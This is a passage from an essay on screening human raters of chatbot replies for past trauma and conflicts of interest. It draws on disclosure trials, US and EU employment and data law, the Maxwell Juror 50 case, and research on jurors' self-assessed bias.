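Simms and colleagues gave the health workers in Zimbabwe the violence questionnaire in one of two formats, chosen at random for each working day. On some days the workers ticked answers on paper and handed the sheet to a research assistant, who scored it immediately. On other days they listened to recorded questions through headphones and answered on a tablet, which then showed the assistant only a study number and four yes-or-no results, including whether the person had reported any partner violence.

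About 41% reported partner violence on the tablet, compared with about 22% on paper. (The paper's abstract and results table give slightly different figures.) Men were 2.4 times as likely to report violence on the tablet as on paper, and women were 1.75 times as likely. For severe physical violence, however, the rate was 9.2% by both methods. The small difference for sexual violence could be due to chance. The trial cannot show whether people who had suffered the worst violence reported it whichever way they were asked or held back equally on both.

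Privacy may not be the whole explanation, because the tablet also read each question aloud, which might have helped people who would have skimmed a printed list. Simms and colleagues also had no independent record to show which answers were true. The trial took place in a workplace, which makes it more relevant to employers than most research of this kind, but it was part of a free health check with referral to counselling, and nobody's job depended on the result, as an applicant's might.

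Other studies have also mostly found that people disclose more on a questionnaire than in an interview. In the Japanese trial, 29.4% of women disclosed partner violence on a written questionnaire and 19.4% in an interview. *Intimate partner violence (IPV)*, a study of screening in Tanzania and Vietnam, cites a systematic review in which computer questionnaires produced more disclosure than interviews or paper. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, a review, describes 250 women who answered by both methods, of whom 34% disclosed on a computer and 27% in person. But it also describes African American women at a nutrition service who were less likely to disclose on a computer than to a person, which may be because some people prefer to talk when they trust the person asking.

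Even so, a screen is safer than an interview with the hiring manager, who controls whether the applicant gets the job. The Zimbabwean tablet is a useful model because staff learned only what they needed to act on. An employer's system could likewise show the manager that someone "cannot grade this developer's models" without showing which tie was the reason.

### "Prefer not to say"

Many forms let people decline a question, but declining can hint at the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have been abused, and ten of them choose "prefer not to say", as do two of the other 80. A manager who guesses that everyone who chose that option has been abused will be right about ten of the 12. The option protects people only if the manager cannot see who chose it, or if many people without that history also choose it.

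If a rater declines to answer a question about past harm, the employer should treat the answer as missing and not let the refusal affect the person's work. Counting a refusal as a "yes" would punish people for wanting privacy, and counting it as a "no" would distort any comparison between raters who have suffered the harm and those who haven't.

An employer should respond differently when someone refuses to answer a question about a lawsuit or a competing job. It cannot safely give her access to the developer's models, but it can offer her other work. It should explain this before she answers, so that she knows which assignment she would give up by keeping the matter private.

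Employers can often avoid asking about past harm by asking which topics a person would rather not grade. People avoid topics for many reasons, including boredom and religious belief, so the employer learns little about anyone's past from the answer.

### What American employers may ask about health

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits questions about health, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), an employer may not ask applicants questions that are likely to reveal a disability until it has made a conditional job offer. Nor may it collect the answers earlier and read them after the offer. The guidance predates a 2009 change in the law that broadened the definition of disability, so some questions the guidance permitted may no longer be lawful.

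The guidance allows an employer to ask an applicant with a broken leg how she broke it, but not whether she expects it to heal normally. It doesn't discuss questions about abuse or suicide. By the same reasoning, though, an employer could probably ask "Has anyone ever threatened you online?" before making an offer, because the question is about what someone else did. "Have you ever attempted suicide?" is probably not allowed at that stage, because the answer could easily suggest a mental illness. A policy of asking about past harm could therefore be lawful for a harassment project but unlawful for one about self-harm.

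Psychological tests count as medical examinations if they provide evidence that would help identify a mental disorder. An American employer would probably have to wait until after making a job offer to use a trauma questionnaire like the one in the Korean red-teaming study, and give it to every new employee in the same job category.

Trial items are much easier to justify, since employers may ask applicants to demonstrate the work. Under the guidance, asking an applicant to lift a box is a job test, but taking her blood pressure afterwards makes it a medical test. Asking for a distress rating after a trial batch may have the same effect, so employers should leave distress ratings out of the application process.

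After making a job offer, an employer may ask about mental health, but it can't reject someone because of a disability unless the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the reason is the person's own safety, the employer must show a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable adjustment would reduce enough. That would be difficult to show for a rater who could grade other topics instead. It would be even harder because questionnaires have predicted poorly who becomes ill.

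The limits on asking tighten again once someone has started work. According to *Questions and Answers*, EEOC guidance reproduced by Corada, an employer generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition will stop an employee from doing essential parts of the job or make her a direct threat. An employer who wants regular distress ratings should therefore take legal advice before making them compulsory. Voluntary ratings given to an outside clinician seem less risky.

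According to EEOC guidance, American employers are legally required to keep notes about an employee's health confidential and out of the ordinary personnel file, even if she volunteered the information. Supervisors may learn about necessary restrictions on her work, but that does not entitle them to the diagnosis.

Recruiting people for their experience of mental illness is awkward under these rules. The 1995 guidance lets employers invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled if a law requires affirmative action or the employer uses the information to benefit people with disabilities. Applicants must be free to refuse without penalty, and their answers must go on a separate form. It is unclear whether hiring people for what they learned from being suicidal would qualify. An employer could instead advertise for "knowledge of suicidal crisis, from work, family or your own life", and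 let applicants show that knowledge on trial items without explaining where it came from.

Under the guidance, an employer also may not ask a third party anything it could not ask the applicant directly. This could matter if a rating platform offers to filter workers by mental-health history.

### Victims, contractors and European data rules

Federal employment law does not protect victims of domestic violence, sexual assault or stalking as a group, but rejecting them can still be illegal. The EEOC's *Application of Title VII and the ADA to Applicants or Employees* (2012) gives the example of an employer who searches for an applicant's name online, learns that she was a complaining witness in a rape prosecution and had counselling for depression, and rejects her because she might need time off. That may violate the ADA. In another example, a manager may be committing sex discrimination by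 turning down a man who has a restraining order against a male partner, because the manager believes only women can be true victims.

A company would run a similar risk if it worried about the impartiality of female survivors but never asked men about abuse. These federal laws apply to private employers with at least 15 employees.

According to the EEOC, some states go further and expressly prohibit discrimination against victims of domestic violence, and some state and local laws cover smaller employers. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that victims have heightened protection in New York State and New York City. An employer there could break the law by refusing to hire survivors of domestic violence, even if the refusal had nothing to do with their health. Companies that hire raters remotely may have to comply with several such laws.

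Many raters and red-teamers work as contractors, but the EEOC documents concern applicants and employees. The ADA's employment rules generally do not cover people who are genuinely self-employed, though a court can consider how much the company controls the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. Some states and cities also extend discrimination law to contractors. A rater's rights may therefore depend on her contract and where she lives, even if she does the same work as an employee. The simplest policy is to ask contractors the same questions as employees and give them the same confidentiality.

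In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation protects the personal data of employees, contractors and unsuccessful applicants. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, including information about mental health, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, which is doubtful if they fear they will lose the job by refusing. Another exception covers assessments of an employee's fitness for work by a professional with a duty of secrecy, and member states can add their own conditions.

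The regulation also requires organisations to tell people why they want their data and to collect no more than they need. A screening question that disguises its purpose is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. If the form has an open box labelled "What happened?", people may write down diagnoses and details about relatives that the employer doesn't need. Offering a short list of answers makes it less likely that the employer will collect health data by accident.

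### A model questionnaire

The questions below are for a company that hires people to grade chatbot replies about self-harm and threats from partners. Nobody has tested this questionnaire, and an employer would need to have it checked against local law. The first two questions have no "prefer not to say" option, but they have a note that applicants may leave them blank and be considered for work on other developers' models.

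| Question | When, and who sees the answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lawsuit over one of this developer's products that involves you or a close relative? | Before trial items and again for each project; the manager sees only whether the person can grade this developer's models | A current stake can exclude someone. The word "products" keeps out claims for workplace injuries, which American employers may not ask about before an offer |
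| Do you or a close relative work for this developer or one of its competitors? | Same as above | It asks about a definite fact, which is easier to answer than "Do you have a conflict of interest?" |
| You would read conversations about self-harm and threats for up to two hours a day. Can you do this work? | Before the offer; the manager | Applicants can withdraw if they dislike the description. Most who stay will say "yes", so the answer is weak evidence of how they will cope |
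| Which of these topics would you rather not grade? You don't need to give a reason, and your pay will be the same. | After the offer and at any later time; the person who assigns the work | It lets people avoid material without disclosing their past |
| Would you like to speak to a clinician in confidence before you start? | After the offer, to everyone; only the clinician | It offers help without making anyone report symptoms to the employer |
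| Do you recognise yourself or someone you know in this item? | A button beside every item; the system sends the item to another rater | Nobody can predict this when hiring |
| Has anyone sent messages threatening to hurt you? To hurt someone close to you? Have you seen such threats made to other people? (Yes, no or prefer not to say for each) | Optional, after the last batch; an outside researcher, who stores the answers under a code | It separates targets, people close to them and witnesses, so that the researcher can compare their grades without affecting anyone's work |

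The last question leaves out self-harm on purpose. An employer who wants to know whether people with a history of self-harm grade differently should commission a separate study, with volunteers whose answers the employer never sees.

The woman whose brother died by suicide could complete this questionnaire without mentioning him. She would answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the third, and might choose not to grade conversations about bereavement. If her family later sued the developer, she would have to disclose the lawsuit at the start of the next project, and the employer would rely on her to answer truthfully.

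## How accurately people report past harm

People may answer even a well-worded question falsely, and an employer will seldom find out. One false answer did come to light in Ghislaine Maxwell's trial, where it was given by a juror who had been abused as a child, known in court papers as Juror 50. A judge later questioned him about it under oath, so the case gives an unusually detailed account of how a survivor came to tick "No".

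### The three wrong answers of Juror 50

In November 2021, prospective jurors for Ghislaine Maxwell's trial in New York filled in a questionnaire. Question 48 asked whether they, a friend or a family member had ever been the victim of sexual harassment, abuse or assault. Juror 50 ticked "No". When Judge Alison Nathan interviewed him twelve days later, she therefore asked him nothing about abuse, and he told her he had no doubt that he could be fair. The jury found Maxwell guilty on five of six counts on 29 December. Within a week, Juror 50 had told reporters that he had been abused, and Maxwell's lawyers had asked for a new trial.

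In *USA vs. Ghislaine Maxwell*, Nathan (2022) describes the hearing she held the following March. Juror 50 testified that a stepbrother and the stepbrother's friend had abused him several times when he was nine and ten. Three of his answers were wrong because of that history, and he gave a different explanation for each.

| Question | His answer | Correct answer | His explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
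| 25: Have you, a relative or a close friend been the victim of a crime? | No | Yes (self) | He thought it meant being robbed or mugged |
| 48: Have you, a friend or a family member been the victim of sexual harassment, abuse or assault? | No | Yes (self) | He skimmed it and took in only the part about friends and family |
| 49: Have you, a friend or a family member been accused of any of these? | No | Yes (friend or family member) | He gave it no thought at the time, and had never considered his stepbrother family |

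He had started the form after hours of queuing and waiting, a few weeks after a break-up. He was sitting beside the noisy table where other people were handing in theirs, and he didn't want to be the last to finish. He also assumed the court would never pick him from so many candidates, so he took little care.

Maxwell's lawyers doubted that the juror had thought question 48 concerned only other people, because he had already answered 52 questions and follow-ups containing the word "you". Nathan believed him, partly because someone hiding a deliberate lie would be unlikely to tell reporters about his abuse and let them use his first name and photograph, as the juror did after the trial. In a video of one interview, he looks surprised when the reporter tells him that the form had asked about abuse.

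Nathan also reasoned that the juror had a strong incentive to tell the truth, because he was testifying with immunity but could still be prosecuted for lying at the hearing. This argument is less convincing, because he had told the press that the verdict was "for all the victims" and may have feared that admitting to a lie would overturn it.

To get a new trial, Maxwell had to meet the test the Supreme Court set in *McDonough Power Equipment v. Greenwood* (1984). She had to show that a juror failed to answer an important question honestly, and that the true answer would have given the judge a valid reason to remove him. The two sides disagreed about whether an innocent mistake could count as a failure to answer honestly. Nathan did not decide that question, because she found that she would not have removed the juror even if he had answered truthfully.

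Nathan reached that conclusion by comparing Juror 50 with people who had told the truth. She had questioned eight prospective jurors in person who had ticked "Yes (self)", and the defence had not asked her to remove any of them for bias because of that answer. By the defence's own figures, 22 such people remained after the written stage, but the court may have found enough jurors before it reached the rest. One of the eight said that an uncle had molested her when she was 12 or 13. At the hearing, Nathan asked Juror 50 the same questions she had asked them and found his answers as satisfactory as theirs. The defence might have used one of its limited discretionary removals against him had it known, but losing that chance is not grounds for a new trial in federal courts, though New Jersey's state courts take a different view.

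In *United States v. Maxwell* (2024), three Second Circuit judges upheld Nathan's decision. They asked only whether she had abused her discretion and did not decide for themselves whether the mistake was innocent. The court refused to rehear the case that November.

In a new petition in December 2025, Maxwell called the omission intentional and suggested that other jurors might have concealed similar histories, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station. Fortune had reported in 2022 that a second juror told the New York Times about bringing up past sexual abuse during deliberations. That juror may well have disclosed it on the form, as others did. Judge Paul Engelmayer denied the petition in August 2026 and found nearly all of its claims procedurally barred, according to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ghislaine Maxwell's effort to overturn sex-trafficking conviction and sentence*.

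An employer who learns that a rater left something out can apply the second half of the Supreme Court's test and ask whether a true answer would have changed what she graded. If it would not have, her false "no" is a poor reason to throw out her grades, but a concealed lawsuit against the developer is a good reason. The employer can also reread the grades, whereas federal rules of evidence barred Nathan from asking how the juror's past had affected the deliberations.

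Courts treat a juror's deliberate lie as possible evidence of bias, because someone who commits a crime to get onto a jury may have a powerful interest in the case. This reasoning applies poorly to hiring, because a woman who hides on a job application that she was assaulted may simply want the job.

### How often people leave things out

Juror 50's omission came to light because he talked to reporters. To find out how common such omissions are, Seltzer, Venuti and Lopes (1991), in *Juror Honesty During the Voir Dire*, observed jury selection in 31 criminal trials in Washington, D.C. They interviewed 190 jurors one to three years later and repeated many of the questions. About 25% told the interviewer that they or a family member had been a crime victim, although they had not said so in court.

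That figure is a share of all the jurors, including those with nothing to disclose, so the share who stayed silent must be higher among jurors who had something to disclose. If half of the jurors had a crime to report, then half of that group kept quiet about it. If 80% did, about 31% of that group kept quiet.

The 25% may also be too high. Some of the crimes may have happened between the trial and the interview. Lawyers may have removed some of the people who did speak up, which would leave silent victims over-represented on the juries. The crimes presumably ranged from stolen bicycles to assaults, and people may have thought the minor ones weren't worth mentioning.

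The most useful result for employers is that almost 30% of the jurors knew a police officer and had not said so in court. Few people are ashamed of knowing a police officer, so shame can't be the main reason. They may have forgotten, thought the acquaintance too slight to count, or disliked speaking up in a crowded courtroom. Applicants will probably leave out some business and family ties for the same reasons, so a conflict-of-interest form will miss cases even when nobody is trying to hide anything. An employer can check some ties independently, since a lawsuit usually leaves a public record.

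Seltzer and colleagues suggested that courts might get more truthful answers from written questionnaires, or by questioning people separately about sensitive matters. Maxwell's trial used both but still missed Juror 50's past abuse, because he answered "No" on the questionnaire and so nobody asked him about it in private. An employer who follows up only on "yes" answers would also miss people who wrongly answer "no".

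People's answers also depend on who asks the question. *Judge- Versus Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (1987) describes a simulated jury selection in which an actor playing a judge or a lawyer questioned 116 randomly chosen citizens. The researchers compared each person's spoken answers with their answers on a questionnaire that used a ten-point scale. People changed their answers almost twice as much for a judge as for a lawyer, and changing the judge's manner did not reduce this effect. The distortion appeared in every age, income and occupational group.

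People probably told the judge what they thought a judge would want to hear, and applicants may do the same with a hiring manager, who has similar authority over them. However, a ten-point scale suits opinions better than events, and people may misstate an opinion more readily than they deny an assault. The comparison also shows only that the answers differed, not that the written one was true.

Health research offers rough figures for how fully people report past harm. If everyone in the Zimbabwean workplace trial answered truthfully on the private tablet, the paper form identified only 54% of the people it should have. In the Japanese prenatal trial, the first screening identified 81% of the women identified across all three, assuming the abuse had already begun by the first. Neither trial could count the people who never disclosed anything.

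Childhood abuse is harder still to measure, because people may be reporting events from decades earlier. In 2019 Jessie Baldwin and colleagues reviewed studies that compared records made during childhood with what the same people later reported as adults, and concluded that the two methods largely identify different people. The adults may still be right, because official records contain only the abuse that somebody noticed and wrote down. Juror 50 told his mother when he was in high school, years after the abuse, and she then reported it to the police. A researcher who had checked police files when the juror was eleven would probably have found nothing and classed him as not abused.

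When researchers have no reliable record to check answers against, they often give people the same trauma questionnaire twice and see whether the answers match. Matching answers suggest that the questions are clearly worded, but they don't establish accuracy, because someone determined to keep an assault private will deny it both times.

The same problem limits what an employer can gain by asking twice. Suppose a question identifies 60% of the people who have experienced harm. If the other 40% missed it through random carelessness, asking again would identify 60% of them, for a total of 84%. If they stayed silent on purpose, asking again would identify none of them. Asking twice also produces more false positives. If 5% of people without the experience tick "yes" by mistake each time, independently, nearly 10% will do so at least once in two rounds.

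### Why a true "yes" goes missing

Juror 50 said he had misread question 48. Misreading is the easiest kind of error to reduce. The question came near the end of a long form, asked about three kinds of people in one sentence, and followed many others with the same layout. Nathan accepted that the juror's concentration had faded by then. A short form that asks about applicants and their relatives in separate questions would be harder to misread.

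His answer about crime is an example of someone not applying a label to his own experience. Nathan found that at least one other prospective juror did the same on that form, disclosing an experience under question 48 but mentioning only a relative's mugging under the question about crime. Nathan also cites a Vermont case in which a juror who had been sexually abused as a child said she had never thought of herself as the victim of a crime, partly because no court had convicted the abuser. Questions that describe the act, as the model questionnaire's do, should bring out some of these unreported experiences.

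A person can remember an event and still fail to think of it in the few seconds it takes to tick a box. Juror 50 described the abuse readily at the hearing, but said that he did not often think about it and that a summary of the charges mentioning "sex trafficking of a minor" did not remind him of it. Giving applicants more time, or asking them to check their answers before submitting the form, might help, though none of these studies tested either.

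Shame and the wish for privacy are harder to deal with, because the person knows the answer and chooses not to give it. In *Sampson v. United States* (2013), which Nathan discusses, a juror did not disclose that her husband had once threatened her with a shotgun, although the case involved robbers who threatened bank tellers with guns. She also lied about her daughter's imprisonment and her own problems with drugs or alcohol. People commonly keep such things from strangers, and a clearer question would not have led her to disclose them. An appeals court upheld the order for a new sentencing hearing because of the combination of lies.

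A person's earlier answers can show that a later one was incomplete. In *State v. Afshar*, a 2018 New Hampshire case, a juror in a child sexual assault trial had not disclosed that a babysitter assaulted him when he was five or six. He had said in an earlier case of the same kind that he could not be impartial. The court ordered a new trial because it saw little reason why he could judge one case fairly but not the other. If an employer compared applicants' answers across projects, differences would be weak evidence of dishonesty, since people become more willing to talk over time. Juror 50 in the Ghislaine Maxwell trial had told few people about his abuse beforehand, and said that hearing the victims testify led him to speak publicly.

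The employer usually cannot tell which of these causes led to a particular "no". A private form may help people who are ashamed, but it does not help someone who was thinking about a break-up.

### People who claim an experience they have not had

People can also make the opposite error and falsely answer "yes", and paying them to take part encourages this. In 2017 Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci showed that some online workers misstate their characteristics to get into studies they don't qualify for. When few people qualify, false "yes" answers can outnumber true ones even if only a small proportion of the others lie.

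Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening survey for a study of stalking victims. Twenty have been stalked, and all of them say so. Of the other 980, 3% falsely claim to have been stalked, which is about 29 people. The researchers invite all 49 people who reported being stalked, and nearly 60% of them never were.

Recruiting raters for their experience would have the same problem. If an employer advertises extra pay for people who have survived a suicide attempt, many of the places could go to people who lack the knowledge it is paying for, even if only a small share of those without the experience falsely claim it. The problem is worse for rarer experiences. For common ones, such as online abuse, real cases will usually far outnumber invented ones.

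Asking people to describe what happened to them, as Prakash and colleagues did, offers less protection against invented accounts than it once did. A language model can now write a convincing story in seconds, with believable details and a few spelling mistakes, and one person can submit different versions under several names. Checking for AI-written text helps, but it can also reject a real survivor who used a chatbot to tidy up her English.

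Requiring applicants to document past harm would be a poor solution. Juror 50's family had at least made a police report, but many survivors have no record, and it would be cruel to make them produce evidence of what happened to them for a job grading chatbot replies. The employer can instead test for the relevant knowledge, for example by asking an applicant in a live conversation what is wrong with a piece of safety advice. Someone who has never been stalked might also do well, but she would still have the knowledge the job requires.

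### How the incentives reverse

The share of true cases that a question identifies depends on both its wording and what people expect to happen when they answer. When a "yes" loses people work instead of getting them into a paid study, false claims become rare and false denials become more common.

Prospective jurors can have a motive to disclose past harm or to hide it. Many would rather be excused, and disclosing a painful past is one way to achieve that. Others badly want to serve. In *United States v. Daugerdas*, a New York case that Nathan contrasts with Maxwell's, a juror "created a totally fictitious persona in her drive to get on the jury". Job applicants are more like that juror because they want to be chosen. Given how much the Washington jurors left out when they had little to lose, applicants may well leave out more, though no study has measured this in a hiring setting. The nearest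 evidence is the study of Australian police officers, who reported fewer symptoms to their employer than to researchers even though they already had their jobs.

The problem also gets worse as raters learn how the screening works. Platforms offer them many short projects, and workers compare notes. Once a few people have said "yes" and heard nothing more, others will work out which answer keeps the work coming. The employer may then see fewer "yes" answers and wrongly conclude that it now attracts fewer people with past harm. It would also have taught its raters that they can lose paid work by answering honestly, which is a bad lesson for people whose job is to report what they see.

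A rule that excludes everyone who answers "yes" mainly rejects survivors who read the question carefully and answer truthfully, while keeping those who conceal their past or skim the form. Employers should want raters who read carefully and answer candidly.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how much these errors matter when an employer uses the answers to reject people. Suppose 1,000 people apply to grade chatbot replies about abuse. The application form asks whether they have suffered abuse themselves, and 200 of them have. The question has a sensitivity of 60%, so 120 of the 200 say "yes" and 80 say "no". Its specificity is 95%, so 760 of the other 800 correctly say "no", and 40 say "yes" because they misread the question or counted something the employer did not mean.

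The form therefore flags 160 people. Three-quarters of them have the experience, which may sound like a fairly good screen.

But the employer's real aim is to avoid people who would misapply the rubric. Suppose 10% of applicants with the experience would do so, compared with 5% of the others, and that within each group the risk is the same whatever people put on the form. Doubling the risk for people with past abuse goes further than any of the research on raters has established. On these assumptions, there are 60 poor graders: 20 among the 200 applicants with the experience and 40 among the 800 without it.

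| | People flagged | Poor graders among them | Sound graders among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the experience | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Do not have it | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 160 | 14 | 146 |

Rejecting all 160 applicants removes 14 of the 60 poor graders, along with 146 sound ones. The proportion of poor graders falls from 6.0% of all applicants to 5.5% of the remaining 840, or 46 people. Rejecting 160 applicants at random would remove between nine and ten poor graders on average, four or five fewer than the question about abuse does.

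An obvious response is to get more accurate answers. The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, only 20 of the 1,000 applicants have the experience, as might happen with a rare crime.

| What changes | People rejected | Poor graders removed | Sound graders removed | Share of poor graders, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 14 | 146 | 6.0% to 5.5% |
| Everyone answers correctly | 200 | 20 | 180 | 6.0% to 5.0% |
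| 5% of people with the experience misapply the rubric, the same as everyone else | 160 | 8 | 152 | 5.0% to 5.0% |
| 20% of them do | 160 | 26 | 134 | 8.0% to 6.4% |
| 50% of them do | 160 | 62 | 98 | 14.0% to 9.3% |
| Only 20 applicants have the experience | 61 | 4 | 57 | 5.1% to 5.0% |

Even if everyone answered accurately, the question would help only a little more. The employer would remove six more poor graders but also 34 more sound ones. It would still reject nine sound graders for every poor one, because the question identifies people who have had the experience, and 90% of them grade well.

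The most important assumption is how often people with the experience misapply the rubric. If they do so no more often than anyone else, the screen only shrinks the pool. If half of them do, it removes 62 poor graders and begins to look defensible, at least as a way of improving the grades, though most of the people it rejects would have graded well. Poor graders would make up half of those rejected only if about 65% of people with the experience misapplied the rubric. The differences found among raters and mock jurors were far too small to suggest a rate that high, and they were differences in leaning, which may or may not be errors.

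The example also assumes that people who disclose abuse are as likely to grade badly as those who don't. Nobody knows whether this is true. The screen would remove 22 poor graders instead of 14 if all 20 poor graders with the experience were among the 120 who said "yes", but only two if all 20 were among the 80 who said "no". Those two would be people who had ticked "yes" by mistake. The second possibility is a real worry if the most troubled people are the least likely to disclose.

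When the experience is rare, mistaken reports from people who never had it outnumber accurate reports from people who did. In the last row of the table, 49 of the 61 people rejected do not have the experience. An employer screening for an unusual crime would mostly turn away people who had never suffered it.

A direct test of grading does much better under similar assumptions. Suppose each of the 1,000 applicants grades 20 trial items, and the employer rejects anyone with six or more errors. If sound graders get 10% of items wrong and poor graders get 40% wrong, the test would remove about 52 of the 60 poor graders and 11 of the 940 sound ones. If the poor graders get only 30% wrong, it would still remove about 35 of them. Trial items cost more to mark than a tick-box, but they measure grading accuracy, which is what the employer cares about.

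The screen leaves the 80 applicants who have suffered abuse but said "no" worse off than if the employer had never asked. They make up nearly a tenth of the raters, but the employer believes that none of its raters have suffered abuse, so it may see no need to warn them about the material. If one of the 80 later finds the conversations too close to her own past, she may feel that asking for a different topic would be admitting that she lied to get the job.

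## Whether people can judge their own impartiality

An applicant who reports her past truthfully may still be wrong about how it will affect the grades she gives. Many screens include a second question for applicants who answer "yes" about past harm, such as "Would this affect your ability to grade fairly?" She can describe her past from memory, but to answer this question she has to predict how she will react to replies she hasn't read.

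In *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, Robertson, Yokum and Palmer list what a person must do to keep an unwanted influence out of a judgement. She must realise that the influence exists, want to correct for it, know which way it pushes her and how strongly, and be able to adjust by the right amount. Someone who says "I can be fair" is predicting that she will do all of this.

A sincere person can easily misjudge their own impartiality. The bereaved woman in the earlier example did not notice that she was grading too strictly until a supervisor pointed it out, and she then corrected it. If the supervisor had told her only that bereaved people tend to be strict, she might have overcorrected and started passing replies that should fail.

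### An experiment with mock jurors

Robertson and colleagues tested self-assessment with a civil case against a doctor accused of malpractice. Before the trial, half of the mock jurors read an inadmissible news article that portrayed the doctor very negatively, and the other half read an article about employers and preventive health care. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Challenging legal assumptions about juror bias* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the study, the negative article discussed previous malpractice by the same doctor.

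Everyone then read a judge's reminder to be impartial and answered four questions based on wording the Supreme Court had approved. They said whether they had read an article about the doctor, whether they had an opinion of him, whether it would prevent them from considering the evidence impartially, and whether they could base a verdict only on the evidence. The researchers classed people as admitting bias if they said they could not be impartial or were unsure.

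All the participants, including those who had admitted bias, watched a 32-minute video of the trial with two expert witnesses, closing statements and legal instructions. Each person decided alone whether the doctor had been negligent and, if so, how much he should pay for pain and suffering. The researchers could therefore see how the people who had admitted bias would have decided, which a court never can. If people can judge their own bias, leaving those participants out of the analysis should make the two halves' verdicts converge.

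According to Plaintiff Magazine, half the participants in a study read a damaging article before judging a negligence case against a doctor. Of those who read it, 87% said they could consider the evidence impartially, yet reading it doubled the odds of a verdict against him. If 40% of the other half had found him negligent, for example, doubling the odds would raise that to 57%. Excluding everyone who had admitted bias made almost no difference, as the odds were still double and the awards still higher among those who had read the article.

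The researchers' own summary also reports that people admitted bias equally often whichever article they had read, and that those who admitted it were as likely as everyone else to find the doctor negligent. The summary omits the sample size, which Chao, Robertson and Yokum, two of whom worked on the study, put at about 1,000.

Older research on pretrial publicity had similar results. The Jury Expert describes a 1975 study by Sue, Smith and Pedrozza, in which people who had seen negative publicity and said they could be fair were still more likely to convict than people who had seen none. It also cites a 1992 study by Dexter, Cutler and Moran, in which mock jurors showed bias even after promising to disregard the publicity.

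These results apply only loosely to past harm. A mock juror who has just read an article knows little about how such articles affect her, whereas a woman who was stalked eight years ago has had time to learn which subjects make her angry. She may predict her reactions better than the mock jurors predicted theirs, or she may be so used to her reactions that she no longer notices them. Robertson and colleagues see no reason to expect different results for other sources of bias, but they didn't test any.

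### The bias blind spot

Psychologists use the term *bias blind spot* for people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Training in impartiality doesn't seem to remove it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) cites a 2009 survey in which 97% of 36 judges placed themselves in the top quarter for avoiding racial prejudice in their decisions, though only nine could have been right if they were comparing themselves with one another.

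In further experiments, Robertson and colleagues tried to use the blind spot to get better answers by asking mock jurors whether *other* jurors who had read the same article would be biased. Participants said that others would be, but insisted that they themselves would not. However, people who had read the harmless article also attributed more bias to others than to themselves. A court using this question would therefore dismiss too many people, and the researchers could not confirm that the question gave more accurate answers.

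If an employer asked applicants a similar question, such as "Would someone who had been stalked grade these replies fairly?", the answers would probably reveal more about what applicants believe about stalking victims than about how the applicants themselves would grade.

People who have never experienced harm can also be unaware of their own biases. Plaintiff Magazine cites a 1997 study by Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff, in which mock jurors who saw graphic crime-scene photographs returned more guilty verdicts without realising that the photographs had influenced them. Distressing material may likewise shift the grades of raters who have never suffered the harm it depicts. An employer that asks only survivors whether they can be fair will overlook other raters who might misjudge their own impartiality.

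### How a doubtful person comes to promise fairness

When a prospective juror doubts her own impartiality, a judge or lawyer often asks whether she could still follow the law, a practice lawyers call *rehabilitation*. Rose and Diamond (2008) observe in *Judging Bias* that judges often word such questions so that only one answer sounds respectable, for example, "So, you are saying you cannot do your duty in this case?" They cite courtroom observations from 1976 in which prospective jurors gave more than 2,000 replies, all but two of which were the expected answer.

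Some of this questioning is useful. *Examining Voir Dire in California* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2004) describes jurors who said they would want to hear the defendant testify. When the judge explained that the law does not let jurors hold a defendant's silence against him and asked whether they could follow that rule, they almost always said "yes". A juror who had not known the rule may really have changed her mind. A rater who objects to a criterion may do the same once someone explains its purpose. But if a rater's doubt comes from an assault, explaining the rubric does not remove the cause of that doubt.

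Questioning can also push people the other way, toward admitting doubts about their own fairness. Plaintiff Magazine advises lawyers who want to remove a juror to tell her that nobody doubts she is a fair person, then suggest that part of her is unsure whether she can set her experience aside. The same juror could therefore promise to be fair or admit that she might not be, depending on how she is questioned. Gordon's dissertation on this kind of questioning, *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias During Rehabilitation*, calls jurors' accounts of their own fairness largely inaccurate.

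A hiring manager who is short of raters may be tempted to ask, "But you'd still follow the rubric, wouldn't you?" An applicant who wants the job will say yes. "What might be difficult about this?" is a better way to find out what troubles the applicant, because it doesn't suggest an answer.

### What courts do with the answer

Courts rely heavily on jurors' assessments of themselves. Hannaford-Agor and Waters analysed observations of 704 prospective jurors during jury selection in 18 California criminal trials. In their statistical model, judges were 71% less likely to remove jurors for bias if they said they could be fair than if they expressed doubt or did not say. (Based on the method used, the figure appears to mean 71 percentage points.) This was the largest effect of any answer.

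The observers rated how sure jurors sounded about their own fairness. The table shows how many jurors the judges removed, grouped by whether a juror's possible bias came from having been a crime victim or from views or concerns about the case.

| Juror's own assessment | Crime victims removed | Jurors with views about the case removed |
|---|---|---|
| Could not be fair | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Unlikely to be fair | 3 of 4 | 7 of 11 |
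| Unsure | 0 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Probably fair, with some hesitation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Could be fair | 1 of 40 | 0 of 5 |

Judges removed everyone who said outright that they could not be fair, according to both the report's text and its table, although the text gives lower totals for crime victims. Of the 18 jurors who had been victims of the same offence as the one on trial, judges removed eight because of that experience, but they removed none of the 25 who had been victims of a similar crime.

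Judges still treated similar people differently. In drug cases, they removed a juror whose best friend had died of an overdose and another whose daughter was addicted. They kept a juror whose husband had died of substance abuse and who said all drugs and alcohol should be illegal.

Many jurors said nothing about their own fairness, and this seems to have helped them get chosen. Among those still available after the judges had removed people for hardship or bias, 64% of the silent jurors ended up on a jury or as alternates, compared with 40% of those who said they could be fair and 12% of those who expressed doubt. Most silent jurors probably had nothing to disclose. But when another judge, Gregory Mize, questioned such jurors privately, 20% had something relevant to tell him, and the court removed 43% of that group for bias.

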